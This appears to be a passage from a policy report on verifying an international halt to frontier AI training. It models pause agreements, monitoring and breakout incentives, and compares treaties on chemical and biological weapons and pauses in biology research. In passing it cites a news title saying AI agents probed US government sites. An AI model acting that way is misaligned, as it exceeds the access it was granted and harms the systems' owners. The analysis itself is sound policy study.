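| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

The numbers come from a few assumptions. Each country values survival at 1 and control over the most advanced AI at 4. The two split control equally if both pause or both race, while a country that advances alone gets all of it. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The payoffs to one country are then:

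- both pause: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- it advances alone: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- both advance: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- it pauses alone: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both advance, so both prefer a joint pause to a race. But a country can raise its payoff from 2.5 to 3.2 by advancing when the other pauses, and from 0.6 to 1.0 by advancing when the other advances. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, and they end up in a race.

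Monitoring can change the outcome. Suppose one country secretly advances, in what arms-control specialists call a breakout. If the other finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and both get the racing payoff of 1.0. If it finds out too late, the violator gets 3.2. The time available is the response window. When inspectors make discoveries at an average rate of m per month and the window lasts w months, the chance that they miss the breakout is e^(−mw). Complying is at least as good as cheating if:

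2.5 ≥ 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) + 3.2 × e^(−mw)

This gives mw ≥ 0.383. With a 12-month window, m has to be about 0.032, or one discovery every 31 months on average. The violator then has only a 32% chance of being caught in time, which is enough because it would lose much more by being caught than it would gain by cheating successfully.

Gan assumes that monitoring costs each country 27 × m. A joint pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept an m above 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056. At that maximum, the condition mw ≥ 0.383 requires a window of at least 6.89 months. If the window is any shorter, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

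### Why the follower needs 12 months

In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind when the leader halts, but takes 12 months to catch up. A follower advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up the leader's methods, which Gan calls diffusion. As the gap closes, the follower has less left to pick up, so it slows down.

A simplified version with constant research speeds gives the catch-up time T. If L is the lead in months and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader halts, then:

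T = L × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

With a lead of six months and u = 3.9, T is 12 months. A follower that learns nothing from the leader has u close to zero and catches up in six months.

The 12-month figure is an input to the model. Gan took it from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios of AI development, and worked backwards to find how much diffusion would produce it. In the full model, where research speeds up, diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured the actual share for any country.

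### How the response window shrinks

During the pause neither country trains better models, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, but that research speed doubles only every year because extra chips bring diminishing returns. A follower that breaks the pause later starts from the same level with more computing power, so it takes less time to reach the level at which the leader paused.

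| Month of the pause | Response window | Discoveries needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, both countries would do better in a race, where the payoff is 1.0, than in an agreement with enough monitoring to prevent cheating. The visible gap between them hasn't changed, so an official who watched only that gap would miss the growing danger.

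The date depends heavily on the cost of monitoring and on how long the other country needs to restart after a discovery.

| Monitoring cost | Window needed | Agreement holds until | With a two-month delay before restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 3.45 months | Month 31.8 | Month 25.4 |
| Baseline | 6.89 months | Month 18.9 | Month 10.9 |
| Double | 13.79 months | Never starts | Never starts |

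If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement needs a longer window than the 12 months available on the first day. If it costs half as much, the limit of 31.8 months comes from the pause's scheduled end. Gan's example is a planned pause of 36 months, so only 4.2 months remain at that point. The follower needs at least that long to catch up, so the leader will restart on schedule before a breakout can succeed, and the game no longer applies.

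### Why the months are not forecasts

Gan calls the numbers illustrative and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The cost of monitoring is also invented, and it covers only resources. It leaves out the military secrets that inspections may expose, the risk that Coe and Vaynman stress in their work on arms control. Inspectors in the game never raise a false alarm. The model does establish the direction of each effect. For example, more computing shortens the window, and cheaper monitoring lengthens the agreement.

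Some of the assumptions favor an agreement. With just enough monitoring to deter cheating, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. To cut that to 10% at the start of the pause, inspectors would need about 0.19 discoveries per month, which would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. Gan's condition therefore deters governments that calculate carefully but offers little protection against one that cheats anyway.

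The follower is also very weak. Its own research matches what the leader could do with 1.7% of the leader's computing. Gan reran the model with stronger followers that were still six months behind but relied less on diffusion. If the follower had about 7% of the leader's computing, the agreement would last only until month 8, and if it had about 18%, only until month 2.5. If it had half or more, the agreement could never start at the baseline cost. A follower with as much computing as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. At half the baseline cost, an agreement with that follower could at least begin.

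However, Gan may overstate what a breakout achieves by assuming that the violator wins as soon as it passes the leader's frozen level. In the same model, a leader that waited out the whole 36 months and then restarted would still be first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field, at month 39.6. A secret advance is decisive only if the temporary lead is useful in itself, for example in a cyberattack.

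A more dangerous race doesn't always make the agreement last longer either. The chance of catastrophe in a race is 40% in the game but 80% in Gan's simulation of AI development. With the simulated risks, the leader would at first rather let a cheating follower win than race, so its threat to restart is not believable. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and by month 10.4 the window is too short. If AI is much less dangerous than the simulation assumes, with a 25% risk from full-speed development by one country, the threat is believable from the start, but a pause is worth so little that the agreement lasts barely three days.

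### Plan A

Gan built the model to test proposals such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They would pause in 2035, when AI reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each country would declare its computing power and open its research to the other. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers would train models only in audited clusters.

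Over a five-year pause, computing would grow about a thousandfold at Gan's assumed rate. If the model's equations still held after 60 months, the follower's catch-up time would be about one month. Few governments could detect a breakout, agree on what it meant and restart their own programme in a month. The comparison with Plan A is rough because Gan's pause begins at an earlier stage, when AI can automate machine learning engineering.

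The parties could add terms that keep the agreement viable for longer. Gan suggests requiring the follower to do as much safety research as the leader. This makes the joint pause safer and therefore more valuable, and in the main example it extends the agreement from month 18.9 to month 25.5. The parties could also demand faster detection as the window shrinks, or schedule an earlier restart.

The most direct remedy would be to stop adding chips. Gan treats the growth of computing as a given, but a treaty could limit it. A moratorium on building data centres works too slowly to replace a training halt, but alongside a long halt it would slow the growth that shortens the response window. It would also cost more, because companies use the same chips to serve their customers.

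### The case that rivalry rules out a halt

Sceptics can accept that a joint halt would be better for everyone and still expect it to fail, because each government gains by continuing development whether or not the other stops. An agreement needs monitoring to overcome that incentive, and the methods for verifying a training halt are mostly unproven. Even in Gan's model, where monitoring works as intended, a race remains a stable outcome because neither country wants to stop alone.

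Events in September 2026 also support the sceptics. President Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, and agreed to share information on the dangers of AI and coordinate efforts to keep it safe. Trump later told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot," he said, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). On 29 September he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety. A leader who believes that rivals promote restraint to slow his country down is unlikely to fund inspectors.

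Half-measures may also backfire. Gan simulated a rule that capped the monthly risk from the leader's AI while the follower kept racing. Considered alone, the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe fell from 75% to 65%. But the rule slowed the leader most when its AI was most capable, so the follower caught up and the global chance of catastrophe rose from 80% to 97%.

Rivalry doesn't rule out every pause, however. In the main example, the leader could stop alone for almost 12 months without being overtaken. If it spent that time on safety research, the global chance of catastrophe would fall from 80% to 29%, nearly as low as the 27% from a joint pause of the same length. But this assumes that the first country to finish also makes the other's AI harmless. If the follower carries on anyway, the leader's pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%. The argument for stopping alone therefore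 depends on what the winner could do about everyone else's AI, which is even more speculative than the date of an agreement.

### The case that shared danger makes a halt possible

Supporters of a halt point out that rivals have limited nuclear weapons and phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Gan adds that cooperation is easier when the shared stake is large and the parties are few, and a pause between two leading AI powers would meet both conditions.

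Their best argument is that the temptation to cheat depends on the assumption that a country advancing alone faces only a 20% chance of catastrophe. If that chance is above 34% and the rest of the game is unchanged, advancing alone is worse than pausing, because the risk of losing everything outweighs the gain from sole control. The game is then no longer a prisoner's dilemma. A government that expects the other to pause does best by pausing too, even without inspectors.

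Trust would still matter, because a government that expected the other to race would race too. Each would have to believe that the other saw the same danger. Sharing evidence about incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in could help, so the agreement between Trump and Xi is more useful than it looks, if the two governments carry it out.

If a government sees no chance of catastrophe in any case, its only gain from a joint pause is the money saved on development. Under the rest of Gan's assumptions, the response window would then have to be about 54 months, more than four times what is available at the start. One such government would be enough to prevent an agreement, and Condon reports that Trump believes the fears about AI are overblown.

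## Weapons and research that faced both kinds of rule

Governments banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war in 1925, the development of biological weapons in 1972, and the development of chemical weapons in 1993. These are bans rather than moratoria, but they show what changes when a rule on using a technology becomes a rule on making it. Biologists have also faced two moratoria on research, in 1974–75 and 2014–17.

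### Why the 1925 treaty covered only use

The parties to the Geneva Protocol agreed not to use poisonous gases or bacteriological weapons in war, but they could still develop, make and stockpile them. Zanders (2025) shows in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* that officials had spent five years considering controls on development and had repeatedly judged them impossible.

In 1920 a League of Nations commission of military officers concluded that limits on making poison gas in peacetime would not prevent its use in war, and that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question. Two years later, a subcommittee at the Washington Naval Conference decided that research into new gases could not be "prohibited, restricted or supervised". Most of its members also thought limits on manufacture impractical, because industry used several of the same gases. Lord Robert Cecil, one of the League's founders,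 wanted to ask scientists to publish their discoveries about poison gas, so that no country could surprise the others. The League's committee on intellectual cooperation could not suggest a way to persuade them.

In 1925 the United States proposed a ban on exporting gases meant for war. Delegates objected that the ban would leave countries without a chemical industry defenceless, while industrial countries could keep making their own gases. The delegates also had no good way to tell whether a shipment was meant for a factory or an army. A ban on use avoided both problems, so they settled for that.

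The Protocol bound its parties only towards one another. If one used gas, its victim could use gas in return, and many governments stated this explicitly when they ratified. The Protocol did not protect colonies, rebels or states that had not joined.

Breaches were hard to hide because they injured people. Italy dropped mustard gas on Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and foreign doctors treated the burns. Iraq used gas against Iran in the 1980s, and in March 1984 UN specialists found mustard gas and the nerve agent tabun at the front. But detection did not stop the attacks. The UN Security Council took another two years to name Iraq as the offender, and Iraq kept using gas until the war ended in 1988. According to Zanders, one lasting result was a procedure that lets the UN Secretary-General investigate such allegations.

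In the Second World War, the main armies in Europe held large stocks of gas but hardly used it against each other. Fear of retaliation probably restrained them more than the Protocol did. Japan, which had not ratified the Protocol, used gas in China, whose army could not retaliate with gas. The stockpiles, which the Protocol did not ban, may therefore have helped to enforce it.

### The biological weapons ban and the Soviet programme

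The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. According to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, members undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons. Whether something counts as a weapon depends on its purpose, so a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, provided the type and quantity suit a peaceful purpose. The convention does not list research among the forbidden activities, and nobody has drawn a clear line between research and development.

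The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet government was one of the convention's three official custodians, along with the American and British governments, but it expanded its weapons programme, largely through an organisation called Biopreparat. Biopreparat was founded around the time of the treaty and officially made vaccines and other medical products. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme, on agents including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

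The first strong clue to the Soviet biological weapons programme came in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The US government publicly questioned this in 1980, but some leading American scientists found the explanation plausible. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. In 1994 Matthew Meselson and colleagues published a map showing that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

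The Soviet Union had broken the convention for 14 years before an insider gave foreign governments a detailed account. Many thousands of people knew about the programme, and almost none of them told outsiders. This is a warning for plans that rely on whistleblowers to police a training halt, because people living in the same police state do not decide independently whether to speak.

Nobody imposed a penalty. The American and British governments first raised Pasechnik's account with Soviet leaders in private. In 1992 the three countries agreed to visit each other's sites, but the visits ended within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on breaches because it wants to protect the arms control process. The private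 protests fit that argument, but the public challenge over Sverdlovsk does not.

Negotiators later tried to add inspections to the convention. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would endanger military and commercial secrets without reliably detecting violations.

### Chemical weapons and Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in force since 1997, bans developing, producing, stockpiling and using chemical weapons. Members must declare their weapons and factories, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch the destruction and check civilian chemical plants. Members may keep small quantities of the most dangerous agents to test protective equipment. By July 2023, members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes.

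That is the greatest success of any ban on development described here. But inspectors can only destroy what they know about, and Syria's government hid part of its programme from them for more than a decade.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 to avert air strikes by the United States and its allies after an attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta. The attack killed more than 1,000 people, according to US intelligence figures in L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials*. The chemicals that Syria declared and shipped abroad in 2014 were all destroyed, and inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities, according to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). But inspectors found gaps in the declaration almost at once. They have reported 26 problems since 2014, and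 Syria had resolved only seven by May 2026.

Syrian forces also continued to use chemical weapons. In April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. The OPCW's laboratories confirmed sarin or a similar substance within about two weeks. By then the United States had fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base. Russia blocked an extension of the international inquiry into who was responsible for such attacks, and OPCW members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021.

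The hidden weapons were found only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 and the new government let inspectors search. Besides the 26 declared locations, the OPCW has information about more than 100 others that may have been part of the chemical weapons programme. In May 2026 a team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, including some of the type used at Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). ThePrint reports that Syria has since found another production facility and a chemical used to make nerve agents.

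Even a cooperative government has trouble securing what its predecessor hid. Syria's army is investigating how 75 undeclared cylinders vanished from a site that it had reported to the OPCW. But destruction has begun. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August. Shatta's *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (2026) reports that Syria announced the destruction of a first chemical missile in November. The OPCW had restored the country's voting rights in July, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

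In Syria, under a single treaty, outsiders confirmed a use of sarin in two weeks but needed twelve and a half years and a change of government to find the hidden munitions. The inspections before 2024 were still useful because they produced a specific list of discrepancies, which gave other governments grounds to distrust Syria's declaration long before anyone found the weapons.

### Two pauses in biology

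In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer genes or antibiotic resistance. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists worldwide to postpone two kinds of experiment.

Forty years later, people worried about research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to learn how a pandemic might start. After several accidents at US government laboratories, the White House paused funding for some of this work in October 2014.

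| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Virus experiments, 2014–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Giving bacteria new toxin or antibiotic-resistance genes; joining animal-virus DNA to DNA that copies itself | New US funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals |
| Who was asked to comply | Scientists worldwide, voluntarily | Laboratories with US government funding; others voluntarily |
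| Exemptions | All other recombinant DNA work, though the letter urged caution with animal DNA | Case by case; 10 of 21 halted projects resumed |
| Duration | 7 months | 38 months |
| How it ended | A conference agreed on containment rules | The government adopted a review of risky projects before funding |

No breach of the 1974 pause is known. The community was small, and a scientist who broke the pause would have had trouble publishing the results. A conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975 provided a practical way to end the pause. About 140 participants agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk, for example by using weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory, and to keep the most dangerous experiments off limits. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into rules for the researchers it funded, then relaxed the rules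 over the following years as no harm appeared.

Compliance weakened once researchers were racing each other. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, competing to copy the gene for rat insulin, used a carrier molecule that NIH had not yet certified. The public learned of it months later from a report in the journal *Science*. By then the rule set conditions on research rather than pausing it, but researchers would have been just as tempted to break a pause.

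The virus pause had stronger enforcement but a narrower scope. NIH already knew what its grantees planned to do and could withhold their money, but it had no such power over laboratories abroad or privately funded work. Applying the pause also required predicting results, because it covered experiments "reasonably anticipated" to make a virus more dangerous. In 2016 NIH asked the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance whether its coronavirus work with the Wuhan Institute of Virology fell under the pause. EcoHealth argued that it did not, and NIH agreed on condition that the work stop if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. This condition in effect added a measurable limit to a rule about unknown results, much as a compute threshold does for a rule about dangerous AI.

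Neither pause shows what a long, compulsory halt would do to a profitable industry. Genentech, the first major company to use recombinant DNA, did not yet exist when Berg's letter appeared. The 2014 pause stopped a few grants and did not affect most virology.

### When inspection is itself a danger

Rivals seldom agree to limit weapons, even when doing so would save them all money. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that countries refuse because inspections thorough enough to rule out secret cheating would also reveal things that would help the other side win a war.

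Their model has one state that may arm and another that monitors it. Leaving out the discount for future payoffs, the state that could arm will keep an agreement that needs no inspectors if:

[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

λ is the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds in one period, and τ is the chance that the monitor notices an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the value both sides save by avoiding an arms race or war, which the monitor can offer as a reward for compliance. G is what the cheater would gain from the new weapon, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

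With invented values of 5% for λ, 10 for S, 100 for G and 1 for k, the right side is 4 and τ must be at least 37%. If satellites and spies detect only 20% of efforts, the agreement needs inspectors.

Above some level of monitoring, inspections also reveal so much about a state's bases, factories and weaknesses that the monitoring state would rather attack, or arm itself, than keep its word. If that limit is 60%, any level of monitoring between 37% and 60% supports a deal, but if it is 30%, no level does, even though both sides would be better off with a deal. Coe and Vaynman prove that without this side effect, some level of monitoring would always be enough, however tempting the weapon.

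Their clearest example is Iraq. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors, because it expected the United States to use their findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The United States could therefore never confirm that the programmes had ended, and invaded in 2003. Iraq had also hidden most of its biological programme for years after the Gulf War. As in the Soviet case, a person exposed what monitoring had missed, when Saddam's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel.

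Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because they might reveal its military weaknesses, while France would not accept general arms limits without inspections. The most successful agreements covered large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards.

The arms races that Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40% of world military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't show how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Their account fits the American rejection of biological inspections in 2001 well. It fits Syria less well, because Assad's government had something to hide and would probably have obstructed inspectors even if they had posed no military danger.

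### When civilian and military uses look alike

In 2023 Jane Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe asked why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. They consider two properties, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, judging by a technology's appearance, how it is made, where it is deployed and how quickly someone could convert it. Integration is how widely the technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy. When military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors must look more closely, and they see more secrets if the technology is highly integrated.

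| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects: long-range missiles from the 1970s | Possible with spies, satellites or restricted inspections: warships, tanks |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Possible with close inspection: nuclear material | "Dead zone": anti-satellite weapons, cyber weapons, drones |

Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 military technologies, which they counted as 29 cases because some changed category over time. Missiles show the effect of such a change. In 1964 the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its space programme as for its nuclear forces. The United States demanded inspections of both, the Soviet Union refused, and talks on a freeze failed. By the early 1970s military missiles sat in underground silos and space rockets had grown larger, so the two countries could tell them apart by satellite. They then agreed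 on limits that did not rely on inspectors.

By contrast, three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and by the 1980s much of the military and the economy used satellites.

The 1925 Protocol fits the theory because it covered only battlefield use, the easiest part of chemical and biological warfare to observe. Chemical weapons are a mixed case, since armies used them for few purposes but the civilian chemical industry was widespread. Governments accepted inspections, but companies insisted on limits on them to protect trade secrets.

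Biotechnology since the 1950s is in the dead zone, even though the Biological Weapons Convention exists. Vaynman and Volpe still count the case as support for their theory because the convention cannot be verified. The Soviet programme makes that judgement reasonable. But a theory is hard to refute if both failed talks and a signed treaty count as support for it, and the dead zone contains only five cases.

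### The cases compared

| Rule | Who had to comply | How breaches came to light | What followed | Effect of rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol | Member states, towards each other | Casualties and samples, often within months | Condemnation; sometimes retaliation | Fear of a reply in kind restrained equals |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Member states | An accident and a defector, over 14 years | Private protests and a few visits | Each superpower suspected the other of cheating |
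| Chemical Weapons Convention | Member states and their industries | Victims for use; a new government for hidden stocks | Air strikes; loss of voting rights | Weak for most members, strong for a regime in a civil war |
| Recombinant DNA pause | Molecular biologists | No known breach | No penalties in place | Weak before there was an industry |
| Virus funding pause | US-funded laboratories | NIH could review its own grants | NIH could withhold money | Laboratories abroad could continue |

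Bans on use did best on detection. That advantage comes from the physical effects of gas, such as the deaths a sarin attack causes. A ban on using AI may not share it, because a forbidden face search leaves at most an email as evidence. The public took two or more years to learn of breaches in San Francisco, Austin and New Orleans, a delay closer to those for hidden weapons than to those for gas attacks.

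Bans on use and bans on development were about equally poor at remedying violations. Iraq kept using gas after the UN had proved it was doing so, and the Soviet Union faced no formal penalty for its biological weapons programme. The most effective single act was the threat of air strikes in 2013, which led to the destruction of most of Syria's known chemical weapons stocks. The states that made the threat were acting outside the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Syria had not yet joined.

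### How AI training compares

Large training runs, like the production of nuclear material, are easier to find than germ laboratories. Coe and Vaynman use the nuclear case to show that an agreement's prospects depend on exactly what it limits. Enrichment is slow and happens at a few large plants, which are the only places inspectors need to visit. Turning the material into a bomb is quick and can happen at many military bases, so a ban on that step alone would need far more intrusive inspections. Similarly, a limit on training compute would require inspecting a few large sites, while a ban on building dangerous models by any method would require inspecting every laboratory.

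Data centres contain many more secrets than enrichment plants do. The same building may hold a company's best models, its customers' files and work for the armed forces. Proposals to inspect AI chips without reading what they compute aim to make closer monitoring possible without exposing these secrets. If they worked, an agreement could include such monitoring without collapsing.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone, because military and civilian systems look alike and AI will spread through both. They suggest that governments regulate behaviour instead of capabilities, though they accept that governments could then respond only after the damage was done. In effect, they recommend rules on use over rules on development. Their forecast is weaker for a training halt than for a ban on military AI, because a halt would cover both civilian and military training, and inspectors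 would not have to tell them apart. Inspectors would still have to tell training from other computing, which is a different technical problem, and the concern about secrets would remain.

Small AI experiments are more like biological research, which the Biological Weapons Convention does not ban. A training halt that likewise allowed small experiments would be easier to sign but also easier to undermine.

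The biggest difference is probably what governments had to give up. President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because his advisers thought the weapons had little military value. Most countries that joined the Chemical Weapons Convention had no chemical weapons or no longer wanted them, and their chemical companies kept nearly all of their business. A halt on frontier training would stop the main product of some of the world's most valuable companies, and governments expect that product to bring economic and military power.

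The research pauses resemble a training halt in that a few specialists can recognise the forbidden work. But NIH could stop a virus experiment by refusing a grant, while no public agency pays for most frontier training. The 1974 scientists also knew roughly what a safe experiment would look like, so within months they could write rules for resuming. AI developers have partial safeguards, such as running agents without internet access, but no agreed equivalent of a bacterium that cannot survive outside the laboratory.

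### Choosing precedents

Supporters and opponents of a halt could both argue from true accounts of selected cases. Supporters could cite the 1974 pause and the destruction of 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons to make a halt sound practical, and opponents could cite Sverdlovsk and Syria's hidden rockets to make it sound naive.

This comparison also covers only technologies that governments restricted twice, so it leaves out those that governments tried and failed to restrict, or never tried to. Vaynman and Volpe's broader set of cases partly corrects this, but it too leaves out technologies that only enable or improve weapons. AI is largely such a technology, so their conclusion about it is an extrapolation.

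Undetected breaches also distort the record. Before 1979, an observer could have cited the Biological Weapons Convention as proof that rivals will give up a dangerous technology without inspections. Some members may be breaking the convention now.

Zanders argues that the Protocol prepared the ground for the later treaties by making gas and germ weapons illegitimate. This suggests that governments could begin with rules on using AI and extend them to development, but the precedent can also mislead because the extension was slow. It took 47 years for biological weapons and 68 for chemical ones, and the major powers kept improving both for a long time in between.
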